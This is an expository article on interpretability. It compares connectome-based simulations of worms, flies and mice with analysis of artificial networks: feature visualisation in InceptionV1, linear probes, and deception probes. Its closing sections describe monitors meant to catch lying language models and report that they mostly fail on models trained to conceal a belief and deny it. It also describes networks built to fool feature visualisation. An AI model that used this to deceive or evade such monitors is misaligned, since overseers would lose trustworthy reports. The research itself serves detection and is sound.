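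The failures also have identifiable causes. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one at rest has no effect, whereas in a real brain it might stop that neuron from inhibiting others. The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea. Blocking an enzyme that flies need to make peptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea, so it probably signals with peptides, as RID does in the worm.

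The simulation's good results concern feeding and antennal grooming, for which both the sensory neurons and the output neurons are known. The tests cover a small part of the simulated brain. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of its 127,400 neurons.

### The same wiring with different solutions

The fly's visual system is a closer parallel to a trained network. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from the map. The eye repeats the same arrangement in hundreds of columns, so they could group the neurons into 64 types and assume that neurons of the same type share their properties. This left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video, without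 using any recordings from a fly.

They trained 50 networks in this way and compared the best ten with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, others when it gets darker. Together, the ten networks predicted the correct preference for all 32 neuron types whose preference was known from experiments. They also recovered the best-known motion detectors, each tuned to one of four directions.

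Both the wiring and training on the task were necessary. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still got the preferences for light and dark mostly right, but did badly on direction. Networks that learned the task using only a map of which types of neuron connect, rather than which individual neurons, also did badly.

Yet the 50 networks did not all use the same mechanism. In real flies, a type of neuron called T4c detects upward motion. Some networks reproduced this tuning, some tuned T4c to downward motion, and others produced no tuning. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so performance barely separated the three groups. In the networks with downward tuning, two types of neuron that feed into T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring T4c in one fly would be enough to reject those networks, and would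 also settle the preferences of the two input types.

A chain of two neurons shows why one measurement can settle so much. Suppose a light of strength x excites neuron A through three synapses, and A excites B through two. Each neuron multiplies its input by an unknown gain, so the output is

$$y = (2g_B)(3g_A)\,x = 6\,g_A g_B\,x.$$

If behavioural experiments show that y = 12x, the product of the gains must be 2. The gains could be 1 and 2, 4 and ½, or any other pair with that product. The wiring and the behaviour together are not enough to determine which pair is correct, but recording A gives its gain and therefore B's.

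Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the general case using two simulated networks. The teacher network stood in for a brain, and the student network had the same wiring but was not given the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They adjusted the student until it matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons. Beiran had reported at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) that wiring often does not determine the activity of a network performing a given task, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

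Beiran and Litwin-Kumar could not infer the activity of the unrecorded neurons without the wiring. With it, the number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning roughly how many independent patterns it contains, and not on the number of neurons. If a thousand neurons, or a million, all follow mixtures of three time courses, a few recordings may be enough. This is encouraging for large systems, provided that their activity is simple and the wiring map is complete, which the worm's map is not.

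### Degeneracy in the crab

Biologists call it degeneracy when different mechanisms produce the same result. The standard example is a small circuit in the stomach of crabs and lobsters, where three kinds of neuron fire in turn to produce the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different synapse strengths and cell properties. They found that circuits with very different settings could produce nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

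The model is tiny. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) uses a modified version with three cells, seven synapses and nine electrical currents in each cell. Parameters also varied widely in more recent simulations. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), the circuits in one collection all fired in the same order with similar timing, although seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of the allowed values.

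Degeneracy makes averaging across animals risky. In the chain of two neurons, one animal might have gains of 4 and ½ and another ½ and 4, and both would behave identically. Averaging them would give 2.25 for each neuron and a product of about 5, more than twice the true value of 2, so the average circuit would behave like neither animal's. Disturbing a circuit can reveal properties that don't show in its normal behaviour. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons, where the resulting shifts in timing can reveal the strengths of individual connections.

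Researchers searching for circuits in toy networks face the same problem, since they find many incompatible explanations. In language models, backup components make rival explanations harder to tell apart.

### Simulated flies and mouse cortex

Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic behaviour is weak evidence that a simulation is biologically accurate. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically. The result has no biological meaning, because worms have no legs, and the trained network had evidently learned whatever the task required.

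Virtual flies became popular in 2026. In March, the start-up Eon Systems announced a virtual fly, which The Decoder described as a complete brain emulation connected to a body (*Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). In its own post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". After the release of the male connectome in September, people on social media posted flies playing video games. Mineault looked at those with available source code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one fly, which played the rhythm game Beat Saber, said it had learned a single track and could not play others.

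A better test also checks the activity inside the model. At a conference in November 2026, 许 reports, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented a virtual fly with 96 leg muscles, each connected to the motor neurons that contract it in the real animal. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those recorded in live flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked straight made it turn. There would be little reason to expect activity matching the recordings from a network that had only learned to move the legs.

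Biologists can sometimes work out what neurons do from the wiring diagram without simulating anything. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from connections alone that six types of neuron in the fly's eye belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and that three of those types, called Dm3, respond to the local orientation of an edge. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from live flies later confirmed the prediction for Dm3.

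A mouse brain has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's, and no complete map of one exists. The largest mapping project so far, MICrONS, covers parts of the visual cortex. It is especially useful because the researchers recorded the neurons' activity in a living mouse before mapping the same tissue with an electron microscope. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) puts the number of excitatory neurons with both kinds of data at nearly 12,000.

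Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, combined electron-microscope wiring with several kinds of recording in a model of about 67,000 neurons. They trained it for about six and a half hours on a single graphics processor, using brief responses to moving stripes, and it then reproduced responses to new contrasts and to natural scenes. But a model that fits recordings well may still mispredict the effects of an intervention. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared ways of fitting models to mouse recordings and found that the resulting models varied greatly in how well they predicted the effects of switching neurons on or off with light.

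### Borrowing from genomics

Biologists who don't know what a gene does often look for other genes whose activity rises and falls with it. They call such a group a gene module and suspect that its members work together. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to a model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks.

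Wang and colleagues made small random changes to the model's weights, favouring changes that did little overall damage. For each head, they measured whether the changes that worsened the model's predictions in general also worsened its prediction of one particular token. If so, the head probably supports that prediction, and if the prediction tended to improve instead, the head probably works against it. This gives every token in its context a list of 16 numbers, one per head, comparable to the activity of 16 genes in one cell. They plotted the lists so that similar ones lie close together, and repeated this at several stages of training.

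Word endings, numerals and repeated sequences separated into different regions of the plot. Spaces and line breaks formed another group, which the researchers named the "spacing fin". It led them to a previously unnoticed structure that the model uses to count such tokens. The overall layout was similar in four models trained from different random starts. But a single dimension, roughly how much all the heads together favour or oppose a token, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation at the end of training, so any division of labour between the heads must appear mostly in the remaining 5 per cent. Heads that vary together also need not have the same function, just as a transistor whose activity tracks the screen's brightness need not control it.

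### What each side can do that the other cannot

Researchers who study networks have much better access to their subject than Randi and colleagues had to theirs.

| | Worm or fly | Open-weight language model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and sign of connections | Estimated from synapse counts and predicted transmitters | Stored as exact numbers |
| Recording | 186 of 188 head neurons in the worm, as slow calcium signals | Every activation, on any input |
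| Repeating a trial | Responses vary in size, timing and even sign | Same activations, apart from rounding |
| Intervening | One neuron every 30 seconds in the worm | Any activations or weights, reversibly |
| Effect of the apparatus | Engineered worms crawl slowly | None |
| Signals outside the wiring | Peptides and other diffusing molecules | None |

Researchers can also save a language model's weights at any point in training and return to them later, whereas an electron microscope shows one animal at one moment. They therefore avoid most of the obstacles that biologists face with the worm and the fly. Interpretability research on a language model starts where a biologist would be with a perfect simulation of a fly.

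That biologist would have other advantages, though. Every worm has the same named neurons, so Randi and colleagues could combine data from 113 animals in one atlas. In a language model, reordering the 14,336 neurons of a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change any output. A neuron's position therefore means nothing, and a second model trained from a different random start may not contain a matching neuron.

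Anatomy also helps, because it rules out most connections. The fly map that Shiu and colleagues used has about 50 million synapses, so at most about 0.3 per cent of the possible connections between its neurons exist. Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much this matters with small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the original's pattern of connections, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. With 10 per cent of the possible connections present, the activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a correlation of 0.85. With 80 per cent, the correlation was 0.38. In a model like Llama, every neuron takes its input from a stream that all the earlier layers have added to, so the architecture rules out very few connections.

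An animal's body also gives biologists labelled start and end points. Shiu and colleagues could start with cells that taste sugar, end with a motor neuron that moves the feeding tube, and look for the neurons that connect them. In a language model, by contrast, questions about sugar and tax law enter through the same table of tokens, and the answers to both are produced from the same list of probabilities.

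## Picturing what neurons detect in the image network InceptionV1

Image networks are easier to study than language models because their inputs are pictures, so researchers can see what excites a neuron. Much of the early work used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Google researchers introduced in 2014. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, put the network at around 10,000 neurons, which is about 2 per cent of the number in Llama-3.1-8B. Examining each InceptionV1 neuron for one minute would take a person about a month of full-time work.

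A neuron in InceptionV1 is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. At each position, the network multiplies nearby activations from the layer below by these weights and adds the results. A function called ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero. A label such as 4e:55 refers to neuron 55 in layer 4e.

### Finding a picture and making one

Feature visualisation means finding or making the images that most activate a neuron. The simpler way is to run the network on many photographs and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. But a photograph contains many things at once. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), a detailed study of a few neurons in layer 3b, many of the photographs that most activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so someone with only those photographs might have called it a clock detector.

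The alternative is to build an image from nothing, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes. The researcher starts with random noise and calculates, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the neuron's activation would change if that value rose slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient. The researcher then shifts all the values a little in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats the process many times. If x is the image, a(x) the activation and η a small step size, each step is

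$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla a(x).$$

This method is called gradient ascent because it changes the image to increase the neuron's activation. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the network's weights and keeps the images fixed. Everything in the finished image is there because it helped excite the neuron, whereas a photograph of a clock may include numerals that did not. For neuron 3b:379, gradient ascent produces a curve.

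Optimising an image to excite a neuron normally produces only one extreme example. For a neuron in layer 4a, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then synthesised several images together and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly detects the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the neuron supported this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. However, rewarding differences can also put unrelated objects into the images.

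### Why the pictures need regularisation

Plain gradient ascent produces an image full of fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but doesn't resemble anything recognizable. This seems to happen partly because the network skips positions or pools neighbouring ones as it shrinks the image from layer to layer, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

Suppose an image has just two ingredients, a smooth shape of strength s and a fine checkerboard of strength f, and the neuron's activation is s + 2f. Gradient ascent strengthens the checkerboard twice as fast as the shape, so the checkerboard dominates the picture. Regularisation means adding a preference for some kinds of image over others. If the researcher penalises fine detail and maximises

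$$s + 2f - \tfrac12\,(s^2 + 20f^2)$$

instead, the best values are s = 1 and f = 0.1. The shape is now ten times as strong as the checkerboard, although the neuron is exactly the same. If the neuron's real job had been to detect fine stripes, the penalty would have hidden them too. Penalties on fine detail do in fact suppress genuine edges along with the noise.

Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. A checkerboard shifted sideways by one square becomes its own negative, so its effect tends to cancel out, while a large smooth shape hardly changes. Researchers can also train a second network on real photographs and search only the images it can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear how much of a picture comes from the neuron and how much from the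 second network. Without regularisation, the picture shows what the neuron responds to but may have little to do with real images. Very strong regularisation brings back the clock problem, because the method becomes almost a search through photographs.

### What the Circuits project found

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used pictures of what neurons detect to try to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative.

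Curve detectors were the researchers' most thoroughly tested example. Layer 3b has ten of them, each tuned to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one, its activation gradually fell and the next detector's rose. The weights also fit this interpretation, since a curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, through positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. The researchers then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using only their understanding of how the original worked, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test because a mistaken account would probably produce a detector that failed.

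For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron 3b:379 had responded to them. The labels matched the neuron's strongest responses well. But the neuron fires in about 11 per cent of cases, nearly always weakly, and most of those weak responses are to patches that Cammarata did not label as curves. The study therefore weighted each response by its strength, so that 1,000 responses at strength 1 count as much as ten at strength 100. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's activity. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because hours of looking at curves had caused afterimages.

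The study had other limits. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could alter a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so even a well-understood neuron can respond unexpectedly. Studying the family of ten neurons also took months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week. At two months for every ten neurons, the whole network would take them about 170 years. They argued, however, that a glance at the pictures is usually enough to understand the basics, as it had been for the curve detectors.

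Other neurons were harder to describe because they responded to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these had something in common, because the synthesised pictures showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies. They regarded such polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them may stand for any of 25 relationships.

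They also found a circuit that seemed to show how polysemantic neurons arise. An earlier part of the network detected cars, and it appeared to pass this signal to several neurons in a later layer that mostly detected dogs. They took this as a case of superposition, in which the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons to save space. This can work if a dog typically excites only one of those neurons strongly. A later neuron could then recognise a car by responding only when several of them are moderately active at once.

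### Tests of the pictures

Two groups later tested feature visualisation itself. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built circuits into networks that made synthesised images show arbitrary patterns with no connection to the network's behaviour on photographs. Such deception is possible because synthesised images look so unlike photographs that a network can tell them apart. Suppose n(x) is 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that gradient ascent passes through, and a neuron computes

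$$h(x) = n(x)\,f(x) + (1 - n(x))\,g(x).$$

If f detects dogs and g detects flowers, the neuron responds to dogs in every photograph, but its synthesised picture shows a flower. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a clean split, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmanipulated networks process synthesised images very differently from natural ones. This makes it less safe to assume that a synthesised picture explains how the neuron handles photographs.

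They also proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for an extremely small class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. Intuitively, you can infer little about a function's other values from its highest point. For a neuron that only multiplies pixels by weights, the image of a given contrast that excites it most is a copy of the weights, so the picture determines its response to every image, up to an overall scale. With more layers, the picture no longer determines the other responses. Two neurons could both reach an activation of 10 on the same synthesised image, while one gives 9 for cats and 0 for cars and the other does the reverse. The theorem shows that a picture alone can't guarantee an interpretation, not that the pictures usually mislead. The case for curve detectors is stronger because it also rests on photographs, drawings and weights.

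In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use the pictures to predict what excites a unit. Participants saw images that strongly excited the unit and images that did not, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. Someone guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The reference images were photographs in some trials and synthesised in others. Participants didn't have to name what the unit detected, so the test avoids arguments over whether a label is good enough.

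The experiment covered 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 170 per unit. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. None of the modern networks did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and Zimmermann and colleagues thought the latest generation might be worse. A unit may score poorly because it responds to a mix of unrelated things, or because the images don't show what its triggers have in common.

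### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

Cammarata now favours the explanation that the pictures were at fault. In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that *Zoom In* had misread both its polysemantic neuron and its superposition circuit. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of AI models, presented the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. The other half of the essay makes a similar case about neurons in language models.

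Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) describes the image work in detail. The Goodfire team changed the regularisation so that synthesis followed the activation patterns that real photographs produce. They also looked at the images that most inhibit each neuron. They interpret neuron 4e:55 as detecting V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. Cats and dogs are so common in ImageNet that the older method had added whiskers and fur to the pictures, and researchers had based their interpretation of the neuron on these additions.

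This contradicts the claim in *Zoom In* that no shared property explained the neuron, and it is more specific than the old description, so it is easier to test. If it is right, bare drawings of a V at different angles should excite 4e:55 about as strongly as a cat's face does, just as drawn curves excited 3b:379. It doesn't fully explain the whiskers, though. Gradient ascent adds a detail only if it raises the activation, so the neuron must be at least somewhat sensitive to whiskers and fur, even if the shape matters more. The round shapes are also weaker evidence than they may seem. ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so later layers can't distinguish a ball that strongly inhibits the neuron from a blank wall that leaves it just below zero. Inhibition affects the output only where a round shape cancels part of the response to a V.

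Cammarata also gives a different explanation for the car and dog circuit. In Leiphone's account, software agents traced the circuit's signals, ablated parts of it, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect any object with two symmetrical sides that faces the camera, such as a dog or a car seen from the front. The older pictures showed dogs because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars and the synthesis got stuck on them.

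Storing a car across the dog neurons would be useful only if later neurons could recover it from the dog neurons' combined activity, and Cammarata found that none do. If that is right, the circuit isn't an example of superposition, however the dog neurons are best labelled. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind the team ever saw, and knows of no published second example. That considerably weakens the original case, which used one circuit to support a claim about networks in general. The lack of a second example is weaker evidence against superposition itself, because much of the field stopped tracing circuits between neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders.

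### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata also trained new versions of the network. Researchers had found almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer easy to interpret. Leiphone reports an estimate from the time of about 5 per cent. Cammarata attributes this mainly to an architecture that overloaded the later layers. The new versions kept the same size and training data but added architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

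Cammarata described versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes as "broadly legible" at every scale, a looser claim than the 99 to 100 per cent for the version of the original size. Smaller networks used broader categories. For example, one neuron might cover all cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for several kinds. Superposition would instead predict that a network short of neurons would start to combine unrelated things.

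The standard for "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own, so the figure isn't comparable with the scores from Zimmermann and colleagues, which measure how often other people chose correctly. Cammarata has made the retrained network available to browse, so readers can judge its neurons for themselves. But the pictures could make any neuron look tidier than it is, because steering the synthesis towards the activations of real photographs strongly regularises it. A useful comparison would apply the same method and standard to arbitrary mixtures of neurons. *Feature Visualization* found that random mixtures often look interpretable too, though less often than single neurons do. If 60 per cent of random mixtures passed, a score of 99 per cent for neurons would still be evidence that they are easier to interpret, but much weaker evidence than it appears.

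Leiphone describes a harsher experiment on layer 3b. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so all the later layers' input had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the original network's ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to round shapes. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically lead to arbitrary mixtures. But the original curve detectors each fire at about a tenth of all positions, often enough for superposed features to interfere. A late layer, where neurons detect rarer things such as particular objects, is therefore a harder test. The smaller retrained networks give more direct evidence about that case.

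Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of them by what the essay calls recursive generalisation. A neuron learns one thing, then extends to others that resemble it in some respect, and then extends again from those. In Leiphone's example, a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things and to animals in fields of flowers, and eventually responds to broccoli. Almost any two objects can be linked by a few such steps, so a plausible chain is weak evidence by itself. Saved copies of the network from different points in training provide a check, because the intermediate steps should appear before the later ones. Cammarata retrained the original architecture, followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret as they developed, and reports that they did extend to related things.

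### Evidence on the other side

The best-known objections to the essay concern its implications for the field as a whole and have little to do with InceptionV1. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports such doubts from Chris Potts, Jacob Hilton and Neel Nanda. The evidence most relevant to the image network is older.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The ten curve detectors in layer 3b leave gaps between the orientations they cover, and the autoencoders found additional curve features that fill some of these gaps. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each respond to fewer kinds of input. If the network uses these features, anyone who examines neurons one at a time will miss them.

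A curve halfway between the preferred orientations of two neurons excites both of them moderately. An autoencoder could list this combination as a separate feature even if the network represents the intermediate orientation only by partly activating the two neurons. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found autoencoder features several times broader than the neurons they came from, and suspects that the tool creates some of the features it seems to discover. Researchers can settle this by asking, as Cammarata did of the car circuit, whether any later neuron reads the combination. For a curve feature in an early layer, they can look for the answer in the weights.

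Zimmermann and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Cammarata's essay, which argues that architectural changes since InceptionV1 have made deep layers more interpretable. Their participants found newer networks no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and perhaps harder. Better synthesis might raise scores in the trials that used synthesised images, but it would not affect the trials that used photographs. Both could be right if the improvement is concentrated in the last layer, or if a neuron can have a coherent function that people struggle to recognise from a handful of examples. Showing participants images from both ends of the neurons' activation range, in the original and the retrained InceptionV1, would test this without relying on the judgement of the people who trained the networks.

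Even if almost every neuron were readable, the network might also use combinations of neurons that no single picture shows. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much these combinations matter.

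## Linear probes from laboratory tests to monitors on Gemini

A linear probe can find properties that a network represents through combinations of neurons, because it uses all the activations at one point in the network at once. The researcher chooses a property in advance, such as whether a text is in French, and runs the network on examples with and without it. The probe is a formula that turns the activations x into an estimated probability p that the property is present:

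$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The list w holds one weight for each activation, b is a single number, and the logistic function σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network's own weights, to make the estimates match the labels as closely as possible.

Suppose there are three activations, and training gives w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. If a text produces the activations (2, 1, −1), the weighted sum is 3 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability is σ(1), or about 0.73. Another text with activations (0, 1, 1) gives a sum of −1 and a probability of about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe labels only the first text as French.

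Probes take little compute, even on very large models. A probe at one layer needs 4,096 weights for Llama-3.1-8B and 7,168 for Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many parameters. The model already computes the activations that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes about 377,000 operations per token, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's own computation. Most of the effort in building a probe goes into the labelled examples.

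### The labels decide what a probe finds

A probe tests only for the property its builder labelled, whereas some newer methods translate activations into words without a fixed question. A probe may also detect a different property from the one its builder intended. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians, which may detect political content in general if the other examples are all names of people who are not politicians, or names of people if the other examples are random words. The builder has to anticipate each of these confusions and include examples that rule it out.

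Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They limited each probe to at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 uses the single neuron that best predicts the feature. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether a text was Python code, while early layers often represented features through combinations of polysemantic neurons. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. As the models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer features, and many did not change. But the researchers could not establish that any neuron responded to only one feature, because a probe tests a neuron only on the examples it is given.

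### When the probe learns the task itself

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn a task from its labels with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be number 17. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

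A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it could identify parts of speech, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units left the real score almost unchanged and reduced the control score to 80.6.

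Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that probes can identify words more easily from that layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. It tested a prompt-based probe, which scored 74 per cent on a control task. That score made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests had suggested the opposite. The network's own representations may therefore also help in learning random labels.

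Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. States from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

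### Information that a network holds but does not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present.

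The probes were right about 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did almost as well on these networks as on networks trained with the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 per cent. In an artificial task with strings of letters, probes could detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random, although it had no bearing on the answer.

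Interventions such as ablation can test whether a network uses a property. Suppose a network has two activations and its output is 3x₁, while x₂ is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. A probe with w = (0, 1) reads the tense perfectly, but changing x₂ has no effect on the output. A common intervention removes whatever the activations have along the probe's direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

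This test can also be misleading. If x₁ happened to be higher for past-tense sentences in the probe's training examples, training might produce w = (1, 1). For the activations (1, 1), the intervention then gives (0, 0), and the output drops from 3 to 0. This makes the network appear to use tense, although only the change in x₁ affected the output. A good experiment therefore also checks that the output changes in the way the property predicts, and compares the effect with the effect of removing other directions.

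The opposite error occurs when a network represents a property along several directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Removing just one of these directions might change nothing, even if the model relied on the information.

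*Legible Failures* (2026) tested models that had to keep track of which items in a text belonged together, and that sometimes gave the wrong one of six answers. A probe read an answer from the activations, and if it differed from the model's own, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's answer. The procedure had no information about which answer was correct. Accuracy rose in all eight models, so on some trials the activations contained the correct answer in a form that the model could have used but didn't.

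### A lie detector for Llama 3.3 70B

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B, often called the Apollo probe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and repeats their work. Each factual statement in the training data appeared twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases using activations from a single layer. For a new response, it averages its scores over the tokens and compares the result with a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses.

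Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test at that false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold set as the method describes, the probe caught 73.2 per cent. Its AUROC on the same test, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.964 according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

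A probe that detects 73.2 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest responses may still leave a human reviewer with mostly false alarms. If 1,000 out of a million responses are lies, the probe catches 732 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged responses are lies.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the Apollo probe, retrained for each model, on a wider range of lies. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses left unflagged. Guessing would score 0.5. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the probe's median score was 0.84 when prompts told or pressured the models to lie. The probe tended to score higher on more capable models.

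The probe did much worse on 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to conceal something. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, since a model that sincerely believes a false statement isn't lying. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies in the original models to 0.52 on the trained ones. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that the threshold caused part of the drop in accuracy. Training was not the only cause, since the probe also scored about 0.5 when a model was only prompted, not trained, to conceal the user's gender.

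### What a lie detector may detect instead

A probe trained on instructions to lie may learn to recognise the instructions rather than deception. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the probes were trained on data in which the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed. Most scored above 0.95 on a test with the same design, but the best scored 0.706 on a role-playing test where the answers also differed.

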